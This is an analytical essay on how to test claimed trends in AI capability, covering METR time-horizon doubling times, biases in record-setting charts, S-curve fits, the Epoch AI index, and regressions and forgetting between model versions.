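Many forecasts and articles show the same rise, but they don't independently confirm it if they rely on the same measurements. Costa collected public records on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026 and counted 71 quantitative measurements, mostly benchmark results. METR had produced 52 of them, or 73.2%. Costa calculates that this concentration makes the record equivalent to about 1.85 sources of equal size. Any fault in METR's tasks or timings affects all 52 measurements, and repeating the results in other publications does not remove it.

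Costa's paper is a single-author preprint. He selected the systems partly for a study of computing power and capability, so the 73.2% is METR's share within his sample, not its share of all AI measurement. A broader sample might give a lower figure.

Costa could not carry out the planned study because only 7 of the 62 systems had both a METR horizon and an estimate of the computing power used in training. The 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, all had a computing estimate but no horizon, and 19 of the 27 closed systems had no computing estimate. This gap does not affect the direction or rate of METR's trend over time, but it weakens any claim that computing power explains the trend, since in Costa's record that claim would depend on seven systems.

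When readers objected that other benchmarks show a similar exponential pattern, Witkin replied on Transformer that those benchmarks share METR's faults, because annotators guess many of the human times and AI companies tune their models for all of the tests. Epoch AI's index uses no human times and still tracks METR's horizons closely, so faulty timings can't be the whole reason for the rise. Tuning could still affect both, since companies can also train for the benchmarks in the index.

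Witkin accepts METR's chart as decent evidence that AI is improving at software engineering, but he disputes that anyone can tell from it how much or how fast. He thinks the chart should not change anyone's view of AI progress.

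## Testing the direction and rate of a trend

Poleg's *The Task Horizon* uses METR's estimates for 26 models to chart the longest time horizon that any AI model had reached by each date. A chart of records can only rise or stay flat, so part of its direction comes from the method, whatever the data.

### How far a record chart rises by itself

Suppose 26 models are all equally good and their scores differ only through measurement error. The first model sets a record automatically. The second has a one in two chance of beating it, the third has a one in three chance of beating both, and so on. The expected number of records is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/26, or about 3.9, so the chart would show about four records without any progress. The last record would on average be two standard deviations above the true value. If a typical error is half a doubling, the apparent improvement would be one doubling.

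METR's series rises too much for measurement error alone to explain. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) counts 28 models in METR's data, 15 of which METR labels as state of the art. Error alone would produce only about four such records. The series also rises by 6.5 doublings from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5.

Luck affects the latest step on a chart of record scores more than earlier ones. Ho and colleagues found the top ten models within about 0.2 capability units of each other, or less than five months of progress at their estimated rate. When models are that close, measurement error has probably raised the record holder's score. METR's error ranges are also widest for the newest models (5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6), so the end of the trend line is likely to be too high even if its direction is right.

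A better test of direction uses data that could have shown a fall, such as results for every model. The forum writer tdko noted that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which METR tested in 2025, had a time horizon of only 39 minutes, compared with about 90 for o3 and 80 for Claude Opus 4. A chart of only record-setting models leaves that result out. Even a plot of all the models in METR's results leaves out some weak ones, because in January 2026 METR didn't retest certain models that were far from the frontier at release.

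Another option is to follow one developer's successive models on the same tasks. On METR's version 1.1 suite, the time horizons of Anthropic's models rise at every step from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Opus 4.6. In the earlier comparison of the two suites, the horizons of OpenAI's models don't fall between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but the difference between the two GPT-4 versions, 3.5 versus 3.6 minutes, is far too small to count as a rise.

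A single developer's rate of improvement is a poor guide to the frontier's. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns Anthropic, whose pace has picked up since October 2025, but Naam attributes much of the speed-up in the company's public record to catching up with competitors.

The direction should also hold at more than one success rate. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Opus 4.5 set a record at 50% success, with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original suite. Its horizon at 80% success, which matters more to readers who care about reliability, was 27 minutes, about the same as older models'. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 80% series had returned to a gentler slope after o3, and some suspected that noise was inflating the recent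 50% figures. The 80% horizon later rose, and by early 2026, according to Naam, METR's chart put Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, at 4 hours.

### How the choice of dates changes the rate

The simplest way to calculate a rate is to compare the first and last models and ignore those in between. In METR's January 2026 table, GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, released 713 days later, has a horizon of 60 minutes. The horizon therefore doubled 4.1 times, or once every 174 days on average. The table below gives the same calculation for other pairs of models, along with the lines METR fitted to all the frontier models in each period.

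| Period | Method | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude Sonnet 3.7 (February 2025) | Endpoints | 174 days |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) to Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Endpoints | 117 days |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Endpoints | 113 days |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude Opus 4.5 | Endpoints | 151 days |
| 2019 onwards | METR's fit | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | METR's fit | 131 days |
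| 2024 onwards | METR's fit | 89 days |

If the calculation starts with the March 2023 version of GPT-4, progress seems to speed up sharply in 2025, from doubling every 174 days to doubling every 113. If it starts with the November version, the speed-up almost disappears. The two versions had nearly the same horizon, so starting with the later one leaves out eight flat months. The comparison therefore depends heavily on one pair of models, although this doesn't show that the speed-up is false, because the flat months did happen.

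Moving the end date can have an even larger effect. On METR's original suite, o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had one of 162 minutes on 19 November. An analyst who stopped there would have found a doubling time of about nine months and might have concluded that progress had slowed. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days later with a horizon of 289 minutes, which reduced the doubling time since o3 to four and a half months.

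A growth rate calculated from two data points is least reliable over short periods where the estimates are noisiest. Lee points out that METR's horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, which suggests a doubling every two months. But the true horizon could be anywhere in METR's range, from the bottom, which would mean no progress between the two models, to the top, which would mean a doubling about every two and a half weeks. Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration was real.

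A fitted line also uses the models between the first and last, so it can give a different doubling time from the endpoints even over the same dates. The earlier comparison of METR's two suites listed seven models with version 1.1 horizons. A least-squares fit minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. Fitted to the logarithms of those seven horizons, it gives a doubling time of about 138 days, compared with 151 from the endpoints. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 causes most of the difference. It is one and a half doublings below a straight line from the first model to the last, so it pulls down the left end of the fitted line and makes the slope steeper.

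A good way to check a fitted rate is to refit the trend with one model left out at a time. Leaving out any one of the five 2025 models gives a doubling time between 137 and 141 days. Leaving out the first version of GPT-4 gives 113 days, and leaving out the second version gives 153. The trend is upward whichever model is left out, but its rate depends on which version of GPT-4, a 2023 model, is included.

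The same reasoning helps explain METR's doubling time of 89 days, which is shorter than any of the endpoint figures. A trend line fitted from 2024 onwards starts with models such as GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024 with a horizon of 6 to 9 minutes on the old tasks, depending on METR's testing software. That was not much better than GPT-4 had done fourteen months earlier. The period therefore begins at the end of a slow stretch and includes all of the fast growth that followed.

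In 2024 the best models' horizons also passed through the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises with task length. Each doubling in that range may therefore have required less improvement than earlier or later doublings. The effect on METR's rate is hard to estimate, because METR assumes a steady relation between task length and difficulty when fitting its curve, which partly smooths out the flat range.

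People often repeat a rate without its dates. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's original plot showed a doubling every four months. The original figure was about seven months, and four is closer to the rate for recent years. *METR Time Horizons* gives four months for models from 2024 and 2025 and three months for 2025 alone. These look like METR's doubling times of 131 and 89 days with the starting years shifted by one. A line through the five 2025 models in the earlier comparison gives a doubling time of about 118 days, nearer four months than three.

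The choice of dates greatly affects forecasts that extend the trend. In January 2026, when the best horizon was about five hours, Cotra calculated that the 2019–2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median guess to 24 hours because the recent rate might be faster. Using METR's 89-day doubling time instead would have given well over 100 hours.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days, using a suite with much longer tasks. This is between METR's earlier estimates of 89 and 131 days. Because METR had changed the tasks, the differences between these estimates don't show that progress slowed or sped up. The new estimate is consistent with a continued rise at about the pace of recent years. However, Newsroom America described the exponential pattern as applying only to some capabilities,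 and METR found that models were weaker on tasks that call for judgment.

The November estimate can't rule out a very recent change either. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would begin slowing in 2026 and return to a seven-month doubling time in 2027. A line fitted over several years shifts only slowly after such a change. Suppose the doubling time is 3.6 months for two and a half years and then seven months for the next half-year. A line fitted to evenly spaced models from all three years would give a doubling time of about 3.7 months. To look for a recent slowdown, an analyst has to check whether the newest models fall below the line, but the measurements of those models are noisy.

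Errors in the human task times have little effect on the rate compared with the dates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data while allowing for failed human attempts and for uncertain or missing timings. Counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR's more skilled participants may have attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested. If they did, the recorded times would be too short for those tasks in particular, and the real doubling time would be shorter than METR's estimate. The reanalysis is a single blog post, and AI wrote almost all of its code, but its result agrees with the earlier arithmetic on timing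 errors.

### Dating a change in Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI's index needs the same checks, but its trend is measured in points per year instead of doubling times. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the capability estimates of models that were state of the art when they came out. Capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. They convert this to a doubling of METR's time horizon about every five months, although their own formula gives about four.

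Calculating the rate from only their scores for GPT-4 (1.60) and GPT-5 (2.65) gives a different rate of 0.44 units a year, just outside the interval. Splitting the period at GPT-4o, which scored 1.77, gives 0.15 units a year before May 2024 and 0.71 afterwards. On these figures progress became almost five times as fast, but the comparison starts from GPT-4, which was a large jump when it came out, and starting just after a jump makes the following year look slow.

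To find a change in rate, an analyst can fit two straight lines that meet at a point, using a computer to choose the meeting date and both slopes that minimize the total error. On the public index, Epoch AI finds a break in April 2024, with growth about 90% faster afterwards. The later rate is about 15 points a year, so the earlier one was about 8. *METR Time Horizons* cites this change as a check on METR's faster recent trend, because the index covers much more than programming.

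A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because the bend can be set to zero, so finding a best break date proves little. The analyst also has to estimate how often a straight trend with ordinary noise would appear to bend this much. One way is to simulate many series without a break, search each for its best break date in the same way, and count how many show a break at least as large as the one in the real data. The test has to include this search because trying many dates makes it more likely that noise alone will produce a large apparent break.

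A single step can also look like a lasting change of slope. The best score listed by Ho and colleagues rose from 1.81 in June 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 2.16 in September (o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first models trained to reason at length). At 0.55 units a year, that gain would have taken more than seven months, but it took less than three. This one step made up about 40% of the growth between GPT-4o and GPT-5. From o1-mini to GPT-5, the rate was 0.54 units a year, well below the 0.71 for the whole period from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The eleven months after the step were too short to show whether a faster pace would last.

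Later data suggest that it did. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, Epoch AI puts the rate since late 2024 at 14 points a year. OpenAI, using an internal version of the index, puts the rate since August 2025 at 16.4 points a year. The OpenAI figure covers only the period well after the step, and it is still about twice the rate from before the 2024 break. The difference between 16.4 and 14 is weaker evidence of a further speed-up, because the two figures come from different versions of the index and cover different periods.

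The index also gives a rough check on METR's rates. Naam repeats a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 8 points a year, the horizon would double about every seven and a half months, and at 15 points, every four months. These are close to METR's own long-run and recent figures, respectively. The rule comes from models in METR's sample, so the agreement is not fully independent evidence.

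### Exponential growth or an S-curve

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues argued that the data behind METR's exponential trend also fit an S-shaped curve that soon levels off. They took METR's 15 state-of-the-art models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted

h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

where h is the 50% horizon in minutes, d is the release date, and γ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. The *inflection point* is where the curve stops getting steeper and starts to flatten. METR's original study had mentioned S-curves and placed the inflection far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it on 6 June 2025, already in the past.

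The two results differ largely because each group measures error differently. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so predicting 2 minutes for a 1-minute horizon counts as much as predicting 4 hours for a 2-hour one. Ge and colleagues use raw minutes, so the first mistake adds 1 squared minute to the total error and the second adds 14,400. The long horizons of 2025 therefore almost completely determine their curve, and the horizon estimates for GPT-2 and GPT-3 could be wrong by a factor of ten without noticeably affecting it.

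Their table of errors therefore can't settle the question. The S-curve has a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, which means typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. But METR didn't fit its exponential to minimise errors in minutes. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and an exponential is effectively an S-curve with a very high ceiling, so the best S-curve will fit at least as well on any shared measure of error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they tested all the curves on the data used to fit them and that the comparison isn't fair.

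Another result in the table shows that the errors are weak evidence about the trend's shape. Ge and colleagues also fitted models that split capability into two parts, the base language model and the reasoning ability that developers added from o1-preview onwards. The version with two exponential parts has an error of 2,875, far worse than METR's single exponential. Yet it can reproduce a single exponential almost exactly if the reasoning part is close to zero. It scored badly because Ge and colleagues estimated it by a different method, one that didn't minimise errors in minutes. The same problem undermines their finding that the version with two S-curves (error 204) makes S-shaped growth more plausible.

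Models released since then give a better test. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection. On METR's original suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had 138 minutes in August, so a curve that fits well has to pass between those values at its inflection in June. That puts the ceiling at roughly three to four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the fit, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the same suite, which is above that range. This result proves little on its own, because The Decoder reports an upper limit of more than 20 hours for the estimate, which METR attributes to noise from limited data.

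Claude Opus 4.6 is stronger evidence. METR measured it on the newer suite, where GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer than on the older one, so the ceiling can fairly be raised by 55% too, to about seven hours at most. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, or 7 hours 38 minutes after METR corrected for noisy task lengths. Claude Mythos Preview then reached about 4 hours at 80% success. METR's 50% horizons have usually been four to six times as long as its 80% horizons, which would put the model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. The June 2025 curve failed as a forecast, and a new S-curve fitted to the enlarged data would put the inflection later.

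Ge and colleagues have a further argument that doesn't depend on this curve. They suggest that capability is the product of several technologies, each of which grows quickly and then levels off. They prove a theorem about S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Each factor grows like eˣ well before its midpoint and stays close to 1 well after it. The product therefore grows like eᵏˣ while all k technologies are still improving. The growth rate drops by one as each technology levels off, and the product is nearly flat after the last midpoint. With three technologies, an initial doubling time of four months would lengthen to six months, then to twelve, and then growth would stop. Growth continues throughout the middle phase but at a falling rate, so a short, noisy stretch of it could look like a steady exponential.

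METR's doubling time has shortened since 2024, whereas in the theorem all the technologies are growing from the start, so the total growth rate can only fall. A new technology that arrives partway through can raise the rate, and Ge and colleagues' fitted model allows for this by starting its reasoning component at o1-preview. Their explanation of the recent data therefore depends on reasoning having arrived as a breakthrough. Under the theorem, growth will stop if no further breakthroughs come.

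Later measurements can test the two-part model. Its base part passed its midpoint in November 2024, and its reasoning part was due to reach its midpoint on 6 June 2026. Each part can at most double after its midpoint, so under the model the horizon can grow by less than a factor of four after 6 June 2026. At one doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach that limit by mid-January 2027. The model's forecast stays close to METR's until about 3 July 2026 and then falls below it. The November estimate from Kinniment and colleagues shows no sign of a slowdown, but it came less than five months after the forecasts diverged, too soon for a slowdown to have changed its fitted rate much.

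Orban (2025), in *Jolting Technologies*, proposes that AI capability grows faster than exponentially. Orban looks for a "jolt", a positive third derivative, which means that the acceleration is increasing. Exponential growth also has a positive third derivative, so showing faster-than-exponential growth requires a line that bends upward on a logarithmic chart, with doubling times that keep getting shorter. The paper includes no measurements of actual AI systems. Orban tested the detection method only on simulated data, where it wrongly reported a jolt in 5% of cases with little noise and 15% with a lot.

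In their abstract, Ge and colleagues deny that the data support exponential growth. In their introduction, they make the weaker claim that a plateau is similarly well supported and that exponential improvement may continue. The weaker claim is right, whatever curve they fit, because an S-curve stays close to an exponential for a long time relative to the uncertainty in the measurements. At 10% of its ceiling, an S-curve is only 10% below the exponential it started on, and at half its ceiling it is one doubling below. METR's range for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 spans nearly four doublings. If horizons were going to level off at 24 hours, a model measured at 12 hours could be indistinguishable from one on an endless exponential.

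## Testing whether gains accumulate

A trend line, whatever its shape, shows only one number per model, so it can't show whether a new model kept all its predecessor's abilities and added more, or lost some and gained a larger number of new ones. Accumulation therefore needs separate tests for retention and building. *Retention* means that the new system still does what the old one did. *Building* means that later gains depend on earlier ones and would have been smaller or impossible without them.

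Researchers who study animal culture have argued over a similar distinction for decades. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018) reviewed the competing definitions and found four core criteria: a behaviour changes, others learn it, it improves performance, and the cycle repeats so that performance keeps improving. The usual metaphor is a ratchet, which can't slip back. Drifting fashions in first names don't qualify because nothing improves, and neither do meerkat pups learning from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, because the habit never develops further.

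Homing pigeons meet all four criteria. In one experiment, researchers repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird of a pair with a novice. After five generations, these pairs flew shorter routes than pairs that never changed or birds that always flew alone. But the pigeons were only refining one skill. Mesoudi and Thornton treat *functional dependence*, in which each step relies on earlier steps, as an additional criterion that researchers have so far seen only in humans. For example, each partial solution to the four-colour problem in mathematics built on the one before. A benchmark score that rises with no earlier gains lost is like the pigeons' route, while building on earlier gains is closer to functional dependence.

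### Two ways to get from 60 to 70

Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, and each of two possible successors solves 70.

| | Successor X | Successor Y |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks still solved | 60 | 45 |
| Old tasks lost | 0 | 15 |
| New tasks added | 10 | 25 |
| Total solved | 70 | 70 |

Successor Y fails a quarter of the tasks that the old model solved, yet it has the same average score as successor X. The losses could be even larger, since a successor would also score 70 if it solved all 40 tasks the old model failed but only 30 of the 60 the old model solved.

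A model can't have lost more old tasks than it now fails, so a model that fails 30 can have lost at most 30. High scores are informative because they set a tighter limit. A model that solves 97 of 100 old tasks can have lost at most three. Evaluators therefore have a good reason to keep running saturated benchmarks. These no longer help to rank the newest models, but a sudden drop on one would reveal a lost ability.

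Epoch AI's index can miss such a loss. In the earlier example with four invented models, the strongest model, S, never took the easy benchmark A, and the formula implied that it would have scored about 98%. That figure assumes that S kept the skills A tests. If S had lost them, its place on the index would be the same.

Successor X passes the retention test but not necessarily the building test, since its ten new tasks might be unrelated to the other 60. The evidence for building would be stronger if the new tasks included old ones as steps. METR's long tasks come close to this. Suppose a four-hour task has 16 steps of 15 minutes each, and any error ruins the result. A model must get each step right about 96% of the time to complete half of such tasks, and about 98% of the time to complete half of similar eight-hour tasks. A model that lost its short-task skills would soon fail the long tasks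 too. Real models can notice and fix some of their errors, so these percentages are too high, but a rising time horizon is still reasonable indirect evidence that models have kept the skills that long tasks use.

### Records set by different companies

A trend line through record-setting models usually connects models from several companies. Among the notable models listed by Ho and colleagues, the highest capability estimate passed from OpenAI's GPT-4 to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, then to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's o1-mini, all within 18 months. Claude 3 Opus was not a later version of GPT-4, so the step between them can't show that any system improved. A customer who always switched to the record holder could have lost abilities at each switch, since different companies' models have different strengths.

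The field as a whole may still accumulate methods, because researchers at rival companies read one another's papers and change jobs. Mesoudi and Thornton describe this kind of exchange as recombination across lineages. Patents provide good data on it for inventions, because inventors must cite the earlier patents they build on. The share of patents that combine two or more earlier ones has grown since 1870. AI companies publish no comparable record of where their training methods came from, so outsiders mostly can't trace how one company's model builds on another's.

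### Regressions between versions

To test retention directly, evaluators give successive versions of a model the same tasks and compare the results one by one. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, did this for six updates of open-weight models. A *negative flip* is a question that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, and the negative flip rate is

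NFR = Pr(new version wrong | old version right)

Successor Y's rate is 15/60, or 25%. In the updates that Sheng and Lu studied, average accuracy rose by 4 to 29 points, but there were also negative flips. One question asked for the weekly income from a teacher's classes, with five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday. Qwen2.5 answered correctly, while its successor Qwen3 gave the amount for a week with only one weekday. On a set of 164 programming problems, each older version solved between 43 and 125, and its successor failed 10 to 17 of those. In each update, the newer version therefore failed at least 8% of the problems the older one had solved.

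Sheng and Lu ran each version once per question, so some of these losses may be chance. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, ran each model ten times on each of 2,000 multiple-choice questions and calculated

RCI = (p₂ − p₁) / S

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct runs for the old and new versions, and S is an estimate of the measurement error in their difference. An RCI (reliable change index, a tool from clinical psychology) above 1.96 counts as a real improvement and one below −1.96 as a real loss.

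Accuracy rose by 2.8 points between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Cacioli counted 306 questions on which performance improved and 254 on which it got worse, so the declines offset most of the improvements. Performance improved overall in economics, physics and psychology but got worse in law.

However, the threshold is too lenient. Cacioli uses a single value of S for all questions, so a shift of two runs in ten counts as a real change. A model with a steady 50% chance on a question would shift by at least that much about half the time by luck. The result for Qwen still holds because most of its shifts were much larger. About 472 of the 560 changed questions shifted by at least four runs in ten, and since only 306 questions improved, at least 166 of these large shifts were declines. Cacioli's figures for an update from Llama 3 to 3.1 are less reliable because the paper gives the share of changed questions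 as both 45% and 62%.

The Llama results at least suggest how imprecise single runs are. Of the 329 questions that seemed to change when Cacioli compared one run per version, 83 showed no reliable change over ten runs. The single runs also missed 179 of the 425 questions that did change reliably over ten runs.

Commercial models also regress. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive versions of four model families grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, kept the instructions fixed, and compared the grades with human ones. Google's Gemini Flash Lite 3.5 agreed with people better overall than version 3.1 did, but it misgraded 5.7% of the passages that 3.1 had graded correctly. Google's larger Gemini Flash improved from version 2.5 to 3.6, then declined slightly in the next two versions under one set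 of instructions.

Among the commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini showed the largest fall in agreement with human grades. Under simple instructions, it matched the human grade on 36% of passages, compared with 56% for GPT-4o mini. With a detailed rubric, it did better than GPT-4o mini, matching 45% against 39%. Even under the simple instructions, its grades correlated with the human ones nearly as closely as GPT-4o mini's did (0.56 compared with 0.61). GPT-5 mini probably hadn't lost much ability to recognise a relevant passage, but it applied the grading scale differently, which is still a problem for anyone whose software depends on the old behaviour.

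### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

Researchers argued over the difference between lost ability and changed behaviour in 2023, when many users believed GPT-4 was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. The June version did far worse on a test that asked whether a number was prime.

All 500 numbers in the first release of the study were prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They tested 500 composite numbers, found the two versions equally bad at the task, and concluded that the study gave no evidence of lost capability.

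Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers and still found a drop, from 84% to 51%. The results conflict less than they seem to, because Narayanan and Kapoor had used only composites with no factor below 30, which are hard to recognise. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. The March version could recognise these easy cases, so it had some real skill at the task, though less than its 84% score implies.

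Much of that skill depended on writing out the reasoning. The March version scored only 60% when Chen and colleagues left out the instruction to think step by step. The June version did not follow that instruction, and its average answer was about 4 characters long, down from 638 in March. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to tell whether the models were getting better or worse in general.

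A fair retention test should report two scores, one with the old instructions and one with instructions adapted to the new version. If only the first score falls, users have a compatibility problem. If both fall, the new version has probably lost an ability.

### Forgetting during further training

A developer usually makes a language model by *pretraining* it on a huge body of text and then training it further to follow instructions, write code or reason. Each later stage starts from the model the previous stage produced, so new training can overwrite what the model learned before. Earlier research on training models on one task after another often found severe losses of this kind, known as catastrophic forgetting.

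Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, looked for such losses in nearly 30 combinations of open models and further training, using 12 benchmarks. They compared answers question by question and corrected for lucky guesses. On a test with k options, where a model's accuracy is a before the training and b after it, the share of questions that should go from right to wrong by luck is

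(1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b)

The first factor estimates the share of answers that were lucky guesses before training, and the second is the chance of getting such a question wrong afterwards. If the 100 tasks in the earlier example were four-option questions, the product would be 0.4/3 × 0.3, or 4%. About 4 of successor Y's 15 losses would then be due to luck and the other 11 to forgetting.

Harmon and colleagues found mostly low to moderate forgetting. Training base models to reason brought large gains in mathematics and logic and generally caused little forgetting, although losses were larger for questions about culture. Larger models usually forgot less. Some models trained narrowly on code forgot a lot and made few gains elsewhere. Part of their apparent loss came from the format of their answers, such as embedding the answer in program code or giving a number when the test required a letter.

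These results make it unlikely that a model loses most of its existing skills when developers add new ones, but they don't show that it keeps all of them. Sheng and Lu, as well as Cacioli, tested only open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Yu and colleagues used the smaller commercial models on a single kind of task. None of these studies tracks a company's flagship models from version to version with repeated runs on the same varied tasks. METR's repeated runs come closest, but a time horizon doesn't show which tasks a model gained or lost. It is plausible that frontier models keep their earlier skills from one version to the next, but this is poorly documented.

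### Whether scores rise together

Models' scores on different benchmarks mostly move together, so one capability number per model fits most benchmarks fairly well. We would not expect this if AI systems were improving through unrelated tricks, one for each benchmark. Ho and colleagues also found that this number predicts METR's time horizons better than most single benchmarks do, with an R² of 0.85 against a median of 0.62 for the 18 benchmarks that had enough models in common.

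Scores rising together is only weak evidence that gains build on one another. Newer models have had more computing power and more data of every kind, so coding and biology scores could both rise without either skill depending on the other. A developer could also train separately for each popular benchmark. To find out whether abilities support one another, researchers need to train a model in one area and test it in others. Harmon and colleagues tested models given extra pretraining in code or mathematics and found that the gains rarely carried over to other subjects. Their reasoning-trained models improved across many mathematics and logic tests, but Harmon and colleagues attribute much of that improvement to better instruction-following.

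### How training improvements combine

Improvements in training methods can also build on each other. Suppose each of two improvements halves the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. If they work independently, using both cuts the requirement to a quarter. If one makes the other more effective, the saving is larger, which would be evidence that they build on each other. If they partly fix the same problem, the saving is smaller.

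Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested how individual gains combine using *ablation* experiments, in which researchers remove or replace one component at a time and see how much performance suffers. They started from a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and compared it with an LSTM, an older type. Multiplying the individual savings predicted that all the improvements together would make training 21.7 times as efficient, but the measured figure was 7.9. That is three doublings instead of the predicted 4.4, so the improvements overlapped considerably.

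Some improvements increase efficiency much more at large scale. In the experiments, the Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing power to reach a modest level of performance and about a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to the amount of computing used in 2023 and estimate that an early Transformer would be 352 times as efficient as an LSTM at that scale. Dividing computing power better between model size and training data increases efficiency by a further factor of 3.7. With smaller improvements added, the estimated total gain is 3,360-fold, and the first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

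If that is right, growth in computing power and the change of architecture did build on each other, because the Transformer benefited more from extra computing than the LSTM did. But applying this result to today's most capable models requires a long extrapolation, since the largest Transformer in the experiments had about 29 million parameters. The result is also sensitive to how well the LSTMs were tuned. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted a statistical model to published results, estimated that changes in how performance scales with computing were negligible. That analysis covers much larger models, but computing budgets grew alongside new methods over the years, which makes their effects harder to separate than in the experiments.

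Because of this dependence on scale, a chart of progress in training methods can rise without any new discovery, let alone discoveries that build on one another. Suppose developers keep using the same improved Transformer, which is always twice as efficient as a standard one, and train it with more computing power each year. Its advantage over a standard Transformer stays at a factor of two, so a chart based on that comparison shows no progress. But Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year. An analyst who wants to know whether recent methods added anything should compare them with the best methods of a year or two earlier.

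Outsiders can't make that comparison for the latest models. Gundlach and colleagues cover methods only through 2023 and exclude reinforcement learning and training for long reasoning, which developers have relied on heavily since then. Companies rarely publish ablations of their flagship models, so there is little public evidence on whether the methods behind the rapid gains of 2024 to 2026 reinforce one another, overlap, or produce gains mainly because computing budgets keep growing.

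## Testing whether progress has sped up, and why

Outsiders can't see most of the methods behind a company's models, but they can check whether the models are improving faster than before. The usual test is a ratio of slopes. An analyst picks a date, fits one straight line to the capability scores from before it and another to the scores from after it, and calculates

r = b₂ / b₁

where b₁ is the earlier slope and b₂ the later one, both in index points a year. A ratio of 1 means steady progress. A ratio of 2 means that a year now brings as much improvement as two years did before.

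The arbitrary units and zero point of an index like Epoch AI's don't affect the ratio of the two slopes, but errors in either slope do. If the earlier slope is uncertain by 10% and the later one by 25%, the ratio is uncertain by about 27%. Nearly all of that comes from the later period, which usually has fewer models. If an index overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, as Ho and colleagues suspected of theirs, the later slope is also too steep.

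### How a steady trend can give a high ratio

Suppose a company releases a model every two months and its scores rise along a straight line at 14 points a year. An analyst compares the slopes before and after a chosen date. Four models have come out since that date. The first three are on the line, and the fourth scores 6 points above it. The slope through these four is 24.8 points a year, 1.8 times the earlier slope. If the next two models are back on the line, the slope through all six is 15 points a year and the ratio falls to 1.1.

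However, many analysts count only models that set a record. The two later models score below the outlier, so this method excludes them and the ratio stays at 1.8. The ratio falls only once the old trend reaches the outlier's score, which takes about five months.

The 6-point gain might also be permanent, with every later model starting from the higher level. A line fitted through six models is then still about 1.7 times as steep as the old one, although progress after the jump is no faster than before. To tell a step from a steeper slope, the analyst has to fit the models from the jump onwards separately, or check whether the gap above the old line keeps growing.

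An analyst who tries many break dates, as Epoch AI did to find its April 2024 break, is more likely to find a false break. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would give a 40% chance of at least one. Tests of neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true chance is lower, but it is still well above 5%.

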